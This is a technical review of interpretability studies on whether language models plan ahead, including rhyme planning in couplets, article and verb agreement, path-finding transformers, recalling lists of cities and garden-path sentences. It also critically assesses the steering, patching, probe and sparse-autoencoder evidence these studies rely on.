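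Several of the 25 words can jointly stand for one idea, so the list is not a set of 25 plans. The lens has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection". A list can also mix a question, an intermediate step and an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight", which are parts of one line of reasoning rather than alternatives, but the lens does not record how the words in a list relate.

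The readout can contain several numbers for a single quantity. The researchers asked the model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, "forty" appeared in the middle layers, with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" nearby. These could be competing hypotheses about the length, but a single, slightly imprecise estimate would produce the same readout if neighbouring numbers have similar directions.

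A word-list experiment addresses the problem more directly. The model read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers recorded which of the words were among the lens's top 25 entries at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at a time, with only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. A list of animals had activated the idea of animals, which the lens displayed as dozens of separate words.

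A rhyme family might behave the same way, though the lists tested only families related by meaning. Two rhymes near the top of a J-lens ranking are therefore weaker evidence for two candidates than they appear. Two endings that shared neither sound nor meaning would be stronger evidence, especially since the capacity for unrelated words is so small.

### Checking one readout against another

The J-lens researchers also returned to the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave an automated investigator the text and four claims about how the model had planned it, together with either NLA descriptions or the top 25 J-lens words at one layer. A language model then graded the investigator's conclusions and evidence. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with the NLA. This gives some support to the main theme of the NLA descriptions, because the J-lens produces only a ranked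 list of words and has no verbaliser that could invent a story. But the answers counted as correct came from the NLA study, so the test measures whether the two methods agree and cannot reveal an error they share.

The restriction to single tokens can hide a rhyme word that the tokenizer splits, and later work has tried to remove it. The J-lens researchers built an "oracle lens" that describes a hidden state as a weighted sum of ten short phrases. Its reconstructor stays fixed while the phrase-writing model trains, so the two cannot adapt to each other as they can in an NLA. The researchers expect fewer confabulations from it, but its reconstruction is much poorer. It explained 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that makes the figure hard to compare with the NLA's.

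*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a more controlled method. It derives a direction for each candidate phrase from the phrase's text alone, then scores the hidden state against those directions in competition with the rest of the vocabulary. This competition is part of the scoring and doesn't imply that candidates compete inside the model. To check the method, the researchers keep the list of candidates fixed, substitute a different hidden state, and test whether the ranking changes. The same check would be useful for rhymes. Running it on many lines that end in the sound of "grab it" could show whether "rabbit" and "habit" rise and fall in the ranking separately or always together.

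## Interventions on rhyme and grammar in open models

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the "rabbit" and "habit" experiments on the original model. Several groups have looked for similar behaviour in open models instead, mainly Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Their conclusions range from planning in every model tested to no sign of a planned rhyme at the line break. The groups differed in the models they tested, the tokens they altered and what they counted as planning.

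The choice of token matters because the last word of the first line already sets the rhyme. Suppose a couplet opens with "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". If an experimenter alters the hidden state at "brick" to resemble the one at "rain", any model that can rhyme should end the second line in "-ain", whether or not it prepares the rhyme in advance, just as it would if the word itself were changed. The newline after "brick" has no sound of its own, so if replacing the hidden state there changes the rhyme, later positions are using rhyme information that the newline received from earlier tokens.

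### Steering a whole rhyme family

Maar and colleagues tried both positions in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all in two versions, a base version and one tuned to follow instructions. To move a couplet from one rhyme family to another, they computed

s = 1.5 × (average hidden state for family 2 − average hidden state for family 1)

from 85 first lines per family, and added s to the hidden state of a single token at a single layer. They then sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines, and repeated this for 20 pairs of families.

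Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. The second lines ended in the new rhyme family about as often as the model's ordinary lines rhymed correctly, except in the models that rhymed worst without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and appears in models as small as 1 billion parameters. For most of their models, however, steering had a pronounced effect only at the last word, where a model that never planned would respond in the same way. The case for planning in those models therefore depends on how steering affects the words leading up to the rhyme.

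Features that respond to words rhyming with "night" illustrate the difference between the two kinds of model. Maar and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that is also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the same words but is inactive on the newline.

The researchers also traced how Gemma 2 9B uses the stored rhyme. In four couplets, they ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two attention heads with those from a steered run. This recovered between 59% and 93% of the change that steering causes in the relative scores of the steered and unsteered continuations. Both heads attend to the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they usually affect the next token only near the end of that line.

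Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the steering method on three of the 23 models and questioned comparisons between models. The difference vector between two rhyme families had a length of 4.0 in one model and 116.1 in another, so multiplying it by 1.5 produces shifts of very different sizes. These figures overstate the problem, because each vector already matches the scale of the gap between families in its own model. Still, the objection is a reason not to read much into small differences in how strongly two models respond.

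### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

*Where's the Plan?* tested 14 models, up to Llama-3.1-70B, mainly with activation patching. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". Both prompts included the start of the second line, "and hoped that". The researchers copied the hidden state of one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, let the model finish the second line, and counted how often that line rhymed with "fear". In one patched run, the model ended the line with "someone would appear".

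In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work over the same layers, and its effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). The researchers call this a handoff. A change to the last word can reach the newline until about layer 30, after which the newline has its own copy of the rhyme information and the second line's rhyme depends mostly on that copy. Patching the comma between the two tokens had almost no effect.

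No other model in the study behaved this way. The contrast is clearest when the researchers replaced the hidden states of a token at every layer at once:

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

To find out how the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B, the researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced, and recorded what each of the top heads wrote at the newline. Then they ran the unaltered prompt and inserted only those recorded outputs. Five heads, in layers 28 and 30, were enough to produce the new rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state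 at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the MLPs in a comparable test. In a simpler version of the experiment, one, two or three heads did almost nothing, so the heads seem to work as a group.

These percentages come from five pairs of prompts, and at layer 33 the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. A larger set of couplets might change the estimates, or even the list of heads, but is unlikely to close the gap between 67% and 2%.

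The five heads read from the last word, so the simplest explanation is that they copy its sound. If so, the handoff is good evidence that a requirement to rhyme with "fear" moves to the newline before the second line begins, but not that the network has already selected "appear" or that it holds "appear" and "near" as separate options.

### Information that is present but unused

The newlines in the other large models do contain the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the newline and from the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the newline probe's advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the largest. The advantage was also clearly above zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing the newline in those two models changed the rhyme in only 1% and 2% of lines.

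These results clearly distinguish having information from using it. The choice of intervention does not explain the null result. When the researchers repeated the test with steering vectors from 1,000 prompts, newline steering reached success rates of 85% to 95% in Gemma-3-27B but again had no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

Calling the newline's copy of the rhyme "unused" needs a qualification, because that copy might still matter if the last word were unavailable. Replacing only the newline gives the model two conflicting rhymes, and Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B follow the one from the last word. Maar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Gemma-3-27B by blocking attention to one of the two tokens or to both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one, but did poorly when they blocked both. The same experiment on Llama-3.1-70B would show whether that model can use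 the newline's copy when it can't attend to the last word.

Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and Llama-3.1-70B does not, although Llama has nearly eight times as many parameters, so size alone does not explain which models use it. Training and architecture are possible causes, but neither study isolates one. Claude 3.5 Haiku is like the two Gemma models here, since injecting "green" worked only at the newline.

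Much smaller models have all given negative results at the newline. Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku position test in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He suppressed features for the expected rhyme family, injected a word from a different family at the newline, and had the model write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the ending was almost unaffected. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" keeps the poem's original rhyme.

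One possible explanation is that Jacopin had picked the wrong features. He had searched for features that directly promote a rhyme word, and these might make a model output the word immediately without representing it as a later goal. To avoid this problem, he replaced the entire hidden state at the newline, at every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a true rate of 1.4%, so any effect in Gemma 2 2B is very small. The two newline states were measurably different, so this small model also stores something about the previous word there without using it for the rhyme.

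Jacopin also criticises the original position test because Lindsey and colleagues give no numerical steering strength for it. In his models, the best strength varied from 1 to 25, and swapping one injected feature for another could change the size of the effect by four orders of magnitude. He also found that random features tend to have their largest effect at the last token of the prompt, next to the word being predicted, so an effect there is weak evidence of a plan. This finding does little to weaken the Haiku result, where the only effective position was several words before the rhyme.

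### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

A model could store a rhyme at the end of the first line and use it only to choose the last word of the second, without it affecting the words in between. To test for backward planning, where the rhyme does affect those words, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what remained. Many words could follow "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model often completes the line with an "-ick" word such as "trick", the earlier words were already leading towards that rhyme.

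In all 23 models, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than to other families. When the models had written the line under steering, the regenerated word belonged to the new family about as often as it belonged to the original family for ordinary lines. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words before "light" to suit it.

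Hanna and Ameisen reached a much more negative conclusion with Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. They then altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, multiplying the original features by −3 and adding the features of a different rhyme at 7 times their usual strength. About 40% of lines from the larger models took the new rhyme, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning.

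To test for backward planning, the researchers took the line written under steering and the original line, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish both while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, that line should make the rhyme easier to reach, but the model reached it about equally often from either line. In the larger models, steering changed the intermediate words more than random sampling did, but the changed words did not prepare for the new rhyme.

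Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs suggest that the model writes most of the second line with little reference to the rhyme. In the graphs, features that signal the approaching line end become active a few words before it and direct attention back to the first line, where the rhyme features are. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these line-end features, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. When they boosted the features early, the rhyme appeared more than two words early, and sometimes several rhyming words appeared in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

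On this account, the model looks up the rhyme late. Hanna and Ameisen still call this forward planning because a representation at the end of the first line causes the later rhyme. Nainani and colleagues also require a planning feature to promote the specific later word, which a feature for part of a rhyme sound may not do. The same mechanism could therefore count as planning in one study but not the other.

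The conflict with Maar and colleagues over backward planning is also substantive, and the choice of model cannot fully explain it, since both groups tested Qwen models. In the regeneration test, a line passes if anything in it favours the rhyme, including its subject. First lines that end in "-ight" are often about the night, and a second line on the same subject is more likely to end in "night" even if the model never planned ahead. A steering vector averaged over 85 such lines could also carry some of the subject. The Qwen-3 test, by contrast, can miss planning that does occur. It keeps steering the model towards the new rhyme at the last word, which may hide a modest contribution from earlier words, and its search for rhyme features misses many of them.

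Both results could also be correct if preparation begins only in the last few words. In some couplets, Qwen-3 14B had a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen steered with similar features in ordinary prose and got phrases such as "had a recurring dream", where the earlier words suit the target word. But even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it.

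### Planning an article or a verb

Grammar is a cleaner test of backward planning, because a short word often has to agree with a word the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen compiled 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which is answered by "an accountant". Only 105 of the answers required "an". The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

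In that model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate features for saying "an", which raise the score of that token. Hanna and Ameisen tested this path in three ways:

- On examples that a model had answered correctly, they set the planned-word features to zero. The probability of "an" fell.
- On examples that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.
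- They repeated both changes while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so "accountant" acts mainly by way of the features for "an", and not by promoting the article directly.

Neither change had much effect on answers that take "a", probably because "a" is the default and the model needs information about the coming noun only when it has to depart from that default. Changing randomly chosen features did not reproduce the results.

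The third test is unusually strong evidence for backward planning because it traces the planned word's influence through an intermediate step to the token it affects. The ability seems to be task-specific. Given sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", small models could compute the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, the researchers found few planned-word features, and their interventions had little effect. In Chinese, nouns take different measure words, much as English has "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planned-word features between ten sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases.

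Maar and colleagues found that steering affected the choice between "a" and "an" in much smaller models. They wrote questions for 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering the model towards "whale" near the end of a question whose answer was "elephant" made it answer "whale" more often and also shifted the article from "an" to "a". The article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

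The apparent disagreement about model size arises partly because the studies measure success differently. Maar and colleagues looked for a shift in frequency, whereas the 80% figure for Qwen-3 14B measures how reliably the model chooses the right article unaided. The question set also favoured small models, since it included only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. The steering vector for "whale" may also include a separate signal for "a", in which case the article could change without any influence from the noun.

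Maar and colleagues partly address this last problem with questions about counting. One prompt described seven keys, four of which were lost, and Gemma-3-27B had to complete "Now there". When the researchers steered the model towards the answer 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and gave the number as "1" in 58%. When they instead typed "is" into the answer, the model never continued with "1". The steering had therefore changed the number the model was going to give as well as the verb. But this prompt was one of the most responsive, and over the whole test set steering produced the target number in at most 9% of cases.

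### Planning and improvising in the same model

Most of these experiments start with a task that seems to require planning. Nainani and colleagues instead built a procedure that searches any output for planned words. It finds the features that account for most of the model's prediction of the current token, then applies their two tests for planning features.

The researchers applied the procedure to Gemma 2 2B on 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version could solve. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the procedure was inconclusive on the other 36. In one of the planning cases, the task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, written x[1] in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active when the model had written only "sorted(marks". After the researchers subtracted that feature, the model closed the bracket immediately, and the program no longer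 sorted by the second element.

By these tests, the same model did not plan its line for the carrot couplet, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features behind "habit" responded partly to speech sounds and partly to words of compulsion such as "must", and the features that promoted "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. A model can evidently produce one of Claude's two candidate words without representing either in advance.

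The code results need more caution, because the procedure can label a feature as "planning" when it does not represent a decision. In a task to find the nth tetrahedral number, Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" in the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before "tetrahedral", and a transformer's activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so the feature at "find" could not have represented a choice of that formula. Subtracting the feature did change the program, which shows that it had some influence but not that the model had settled on "2".

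### Two named candidates in one pass

Nearly all of these interventions concern one rhyme family or one planned word. The handoff in Gemma-3-27B moves a rhyme from one family to another, and "accountant" has no competing candidate in its sentence. Even Jacopin, who followed the Haiku design most closely, suppressed a whole family and injected a word he had chosen himself. Two experiments come closer to the case of "rabbit" and "habit", but fall short for different reasons.

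In the tetrahedral task, the base version of Gemma 2 2B wrote an incorrect formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). Nainani and colleagues found features for two later tokens, "2" and the minus sign, which they describe as competing plans. When they suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. This is the only case in the five studies where researchers identified two specific candidates that the model itself had formed and then removed one.

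However, this is weak evidence for competition. The incorrect formula also contains a "2", so the "2" features may have supported both formulas, and the two tokens are not clear alternatives as two rhyme words are. The researchers also report only the output program, and the additive null model could produce the same switch.

In the other experiment, Maar and colleagues selected a handful of first lines that a model completed with "night" at least 80% of the time, and a handful that met the same threshold for "light". They used the difference between the two groups' average newline states to steer a new couplet whose first line ended in "tight", which rhymes with both words. The steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B.

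Since both words satisfy the same rhyme, the larger shift cannot come from the rhyme sound alone. Something in Gemma-3-27B at the newline makes one word more likely than the other, though it may represent the line's subject rather than the word itself. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. A vector estimated from so few lines may also be inaccurate, although a few examples were enough to steer their strongest models between rhyme families.

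The design cannot test whether the two words interact. Its steering vector is the "night" average minus the "light" average, so adding it both strengthens whatever represents "night" and weakens whatever represents "light". If "light" then becomes less likely, subtracting the "light" average may have caused the drop directly, without any contribution from "night".

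## Tasks built to have more than one right answer

In a couplet, researchers can identify the alternatives only by searching inside the model or sampling many lines. Other tasks have several right answers that researchers can list beforehand. When the model gives one, they know which others to look for in the hidden states, and can compare an unchosen right answer with a wrong one of the same form. Researchers have done this with routes through a graph, lists of facts, and sentences that can be read in two ways.

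### Two routes through a graph

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed a path-finding task to test for branch awareness, their term for holding several possible continuations and comparing them. They trained 12-layer transformers, with the same design as the smallest GPT-3 model, on 16 million problems. Each prompt lists the connections of a graph as pairs of numbered nodes in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Paths have two inner nodes in short problems and four in long ones. In a short problem, "1 9 5 2" and "1 3 7 2" might both be correct. The graph also contains one or two decoys, paths of the same length that start at node 1 but don't end at node 2. The inner nodes get new random numbers in every problem, so "9" has no fixed meaning from one graph to the next.

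The researchers took problems that the model had solved and asked whether its hidden states for the prompt, computed before the answer, carried more information about the unused correct path than about a decoy. For a short problem, those hidden states contain about 591,360 numbers on average, far too many for a direct estimate. The researchers therefore compressed them with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE):

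1. An encoder network turns all the hidden states for a prompt, except those of the last layer, into one vector **r**.
2. The method replaces **r** with the nearest of 256 learned vectors **e**₁ to **e**₂₅₆. The number of that vector is the prompt's code.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the hidden states from the chosen vector. Training reduces its error and also encourages the 256 vectors to stay distinct and in use.
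4. For short problems, a second VQ-VAE assigns each path one of 512 codes.

If a is the code for the hidden states and b the code for a path, the mutual information between them is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes and the probabilities come from counting how often the codes occur together. It is zero when knowing one code says nothing about the other. The researchers calculated it once for the unused correct path and once for the decoy, and divided the first result by the second.

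The ratio can be large even when neither relationship is strong. Suppose there were only two codes of each kind, all equally common. If guesses based on the hidden-state code were right 75% of the time for the alternative path's code and 60% of the time for the decoy's code, the mutual information would be 0.19 bits and 0.03 bits respectively, a ratio of 6.5.

The researchers compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, in which extra output layers also learn to predict the token after next. Both kinds of model generate one token at a time when tested.

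| Problems | Training | Ratio of alternative to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next-token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 92% |
| Short | Multi-token | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 88% |
| Long | Next-token | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 60% |
| Long | Multi-token | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, and on each set of problems the more accurate type of model has the higher ratio. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a model that solves the task more reliably also keeps richer information about the branches, but two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend.

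The ratios are lower on long problems partly because the method changed. There are too many possible long paths to give each a code, so the researchers calculated the mutual information between the hidden-state code and each inner node separately, then averaged over the nodes. Ratios for single nodes are on a different scale from ratios for whole paths.

### Why the decoy is an imperfect comparison

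The correct paths and the decoys have no inner nodes in common, which rules out simple overlap as an explanation. But both correct paths end at node 2, and no decoy does. The program that generates the graphs adds random side branches to make the paths less obvious, but never adds one to node 2. Node 2 therefore has exactly two neighbours, which are always the last inner nodes of the two correct paths. A model that stored only these neighbours would carry information about the unused path and none about the decoy.

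If the network encoded every connection in the prompt equally well, we would expect a ratio near 1, because the decoy's connections are in the prompt too. Encoding the graph would raise the ratio only if some connections were more prominent than others. This is plausible here because the goal has the same number in every problem and so provides a fixed reference point. The code is also too coarse to identify even one short path completely. Its 256 values can carry at most 8 bits, while specifying the path's two inner nodes takes about 9.3 bits (there are 26 × 25 possibilities). A feature as regular as the goal's neighbours could easily dominate the code.

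On long problems, a modest effect of this kind would be enough. Suppose that the code carries r times as much information about the node next to the goal as about any other inner node, and treats the other nodes of a correct path exactly like those of a decoy. Averaging over four inner nodes gives a ratio of

(r + 3) / 4,

which equals 1.45 when r is 2.8 and 1.82 when r is about 4.3. The measured ratios could therefore arise even if the hidden states carried no extra information about the first three inner nodes of the unused path.

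Another result from the same study fits this explanation. On short problems, the prompt's hidden states carried more information about the model's choice of the second inner node, the one next to the goal, than about its choice of the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

Other small transformers do work backwards. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a 6-layer model that finds paths in trees with 16 nodes. The model's first layer stores each connection at a single token position. Attention heads in the following layers start at the goal and climb one connection per layer, up to five. To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant step. Performance on paths of up to five connections barely changed, as expected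 if the head passes on only that node.

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at token positions it does not otherwise need, and joins them at the end. Replacing the stored partial paths had little or no effect on paths of up to five connections, but a significant effect on longer ones. So this model holds and uses several partial paths at once, although a tree has only one correct path to the goal and the partial paths are not rival answers.

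*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes an even more parallel method in small transformers trained on graphs, some of which had several correct paths. The network appears to keep a set of reachable nodes for every node at once, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer has recorded that node 1 can reach node 3 and that node 3 can reach node 5, the next can record that node 1 can reach node 5.

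Either method would find both correct paths in the problems of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. A search back from node 2 reaches the inner nodes of both paths and never reaches a decoy. The unused path would then be present in the network as a by-product of the search, not because the network had kept it in reserve or compared it with the other path.

A decoy that ended at node 2 but started somewhere other than node 1 would help separate these explanations, because it would touch the goal and still be wrong. If the unused correct path still had a clear advantage over this decoy, the hidden states would have to contain more than the goal's surroundings. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the ratio comes from the prompt and the compression alone.

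Even with better decoys, the ratio would be an average over many problems, so it could exceed 1 even if no single pass held both correct paths. The researchers also did not intervene on the hidden states, so the study does not show that information about the unused path affects the answer.

### Listing the cities of a country

Questions with many answers let researchers examine individual candidates more directly. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For China, both models answered Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. A model could produce this list by recalling a different city at each step, or by recalling all the cities at every step and suppressing those it has already written.

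To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers examined what each attention layer and each MLP adds to the hidden state just before an answer. They read each addition with the logit lens, which approximates its contribution to every token's score. They then followed the first tokens of the three answers through the layers, using only the lists in which all three answers were correct. These made up about 70% of the lists for countries, but only 10% to 15% for artists and actors.

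The results support the second mechanism. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the country to the last position. From the middle to the late layers, the MLPs raise the scores of all three cities, whether or not the model has already written them. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the scores of the cities already in the list, and the MLPs lower them further. The MLPs are therefore already raising the scores of "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou" when the model is about to write "Beijing".

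The published curves are averages over many lists, but averaging matters less here than in the path-finding study. The models always output the most likely token, so the first answer was the top candidate in every pass at the first step. If the second and third answers have positive average contributions at that step, they must have received support in at least some of the passes that produced the first answer.

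The researchers compared the contributions with zero, so a positive value could partly reflect a general boost for city names. Comparing Shanghai with cities in other countries would show how much of the boost depends on the question. The cities are also possible next tokens, like the sports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could name, so the result doesn't show that the model was preparing for a later position.

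Yan and Jia used two kinds of intervention to find out which parts of the text affected the model's prediction. In the first, they added noise to the tokens for the country or the earlier answers, which disrupts the prediction, and then restored the original activations of selected components. The best restorations raised the probability of the correct answer by about 0.55 or more, so information from both the country and the earlier answers affects what the model writes next.

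In the second, they prevented the last position from attending to chosen tokens and measured how the MLPs' contributions changed. Attending to "Beijing" leads the late MLPs to lower the score of "Beijing" and raise those of "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou". The final softmax cannot explain this effect, because the scores are measured inside the network. One answer does affect others here, but "Beijing" is already part of the text by then. Reading the name of a Chinese city could help a model recall other Chinese cities, whether or not that name had ever been a candidate.

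The additive null model can account for the order of the list. Suppose that recall contributes 6 to the score of Beijing, 5 to Shanghai and 4 to Guangzhou at every step, and that the model subtracts 4 from any city it has already written:

| Step | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangzhou | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Beijing |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Shanghai |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Guangzhou |

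The model produces three different cities without the strength of Shanghai affecting Guangzhou at any step. Each penalty depends on the text and applies only to the city named there.

Yan and Jia suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent, because attention heads that frequently raise one of the tracked tokens also tend to frequently lower one. They counted a head as raising or lowering a token when its contribution was more than one standard deviation above or below the layer's average. A head whose outputs are simply larger than its neighbours' would often be counted as doing both, so the correlation is weak evidence of a link between the two processes.

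When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to itself, the late MLPs raised the scores of all three answers more than before, with the largest increase for the answer that was due. The researchers interpret this as a backup mechanism. If one candidate rises after an experimenter suppresses another, the cause could be a similar mechanism rather than competition between them, so the experimenter needs to check whether unrelated candidates rise too.

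### Sentences with two readings

In a garden-path sentence, the opening words suggest one structure and a later word reveals another. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed. If "was" follows, "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. The alternatives here are interpretations of text the model has already read, and each makes a different next token likely.

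Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for both readings in Pythia-70m, a very small open model, and repeated the main experiments on Gemma 2 2B. They analysed two types of sentence, with 24 examples of each. The second type includes "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" is the object of "knew" if a full stop follows and the subject of a new clause if "was" follows. For every ambiguous opening, they also wrote versions that allow only one reading, for example by replacing "signed" with "rejected" or "arrived".

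They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active features, and looked for features that influenced the difference

m = p(token that fits the first reading) − p("was").

They estimated how much m would change if each feature were set to zero, and labelled the most influential ones by hand. In Pythia-70m, this left 65 features for the "politician" sentences and 155 for the "guitarist" sentences. Many of the features in the early layers respond to single words such as "the". Later layers contain features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, and these features distinguish the two readings.

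To test these later features, the researchers changed them while the model read the sentence. For the "politician" sentences, they set subject features to 2.0 and object features to zero at the last noun, and moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun back to the verb. This switched the model's preference from the comma to "was". The opposite changes to subject and object features reversed its preference for "was" in the "guitarist" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The result held on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

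In Gemma 2 2B, the reversal on the "guitarist" sentences was less convincing. The probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004 and overtook that of "was", but both probabilities were so small that the model probably ranked some other continuation higher.

Next, the researchers checked which features were active in Pythia-70m when they did not intervene on it. For both types of sentence, the features for each reading had activations between 0.27 and 0.41 on average, and on average more than half of them were active. If every sentence activated features for only one reading, the percentages for the two readings could not add up to more than 100%, so at least some sentences must have activated features for both readings in the same pass.

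An active subject feature is not conclusive evidence that the model represents the reading in which "the bill" is a subject. Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the last noun, and it gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last. But the probe usually gave some probability to both readings even in the unambiguous sentences, so part of the apparent ambiguity comes from the probe. The features would need the same check against unambiguous sentences.

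The selected features also only roughly explain the model's behaviour. A perfect set alone would reproduce 100% of the model's preference. The sets for Pythia-70m reproduced 348% for the "politician" sentences and 20% for the "guitarist" sentences, so important features are missing from both.

These interventions show that features for a reading can affect the next token. The researchers strengthened one set of features and weakened the other at the same time, so the results do not show that one reading suppresses the other. The researchers also did not test the connections between features, and they say it is still unclear whether language models have any mechanism for deciding between incompatible readings.

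In Gemma 2 2B, the features for the two readings also had little influence on the model's answers to later questions about the sentence. After a sentence such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the researchers asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. The model answered 83% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. But the features it used to answer barely overlapped with those it had used to predict the next word, and changing the earlier features had little effect on the answers. A representation can therefore affect the next word without determining how the model later interprets the sentence.

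Later work has raised doubts about sparse autoencoders as a measuring tool. *Priors in Time* (2025) examined 50 garden-path sentences similar to "The old man the boat" and found that the similarity between sparse-autoencoder codes for different parts of a sentence depended heavily on the type of sentence. A separate component, designed to capture what the earlier context predicts, was almost unaffected by sentence type. Features that treat each token separately may therefore miss some structure a model carries from one word to the next.

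Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, used a different kind of model, in which the number of readings is known. It builds explicit grammatical structures, or parses, as it reads, and predicts the next word by averaging over them:

p(next word) = Σ p(next word | parse) p(parse).

The researchers limited the model to between 1 and 1,000 parses at a time. With fewer parses, the word that reveals the true structure became more surprising, but the effect remained far smaller than the delay in human readers, even when the researchers removed every parse consistent with the correct interpretation. Comparing a language model's surprise with human reading times is therefore a poor way to tell how many interpretations the model holds.

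Their model is also a clear example of comparison. After each word it ranks the parses by probability and discards those below the limit, so whether one parse survives depends on how probable the others are. The averaging formula alone doesn't create this dependence. Neither the features nor the probe in Hanna and Mueller's study shows a step like this discarding.

### From alternatives to interaction

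The three tasks provide different parts of the evidence needed to show that candidates compete:

| Task | Alternatives in one pass | Causal role | One alternative acting on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-finding | Not shown, because the ratio is an average over problems | Not tested | Not tested |
| Listing facts | Good evidence that several answers receive support together | Shown for the country and the earlier answers in the text, but not for an answer still to come | Shown only for an answer already written |
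| Garden-path sentences | Some passes activate features for both readings | Shown for groups of features changed together | Not tested separately |

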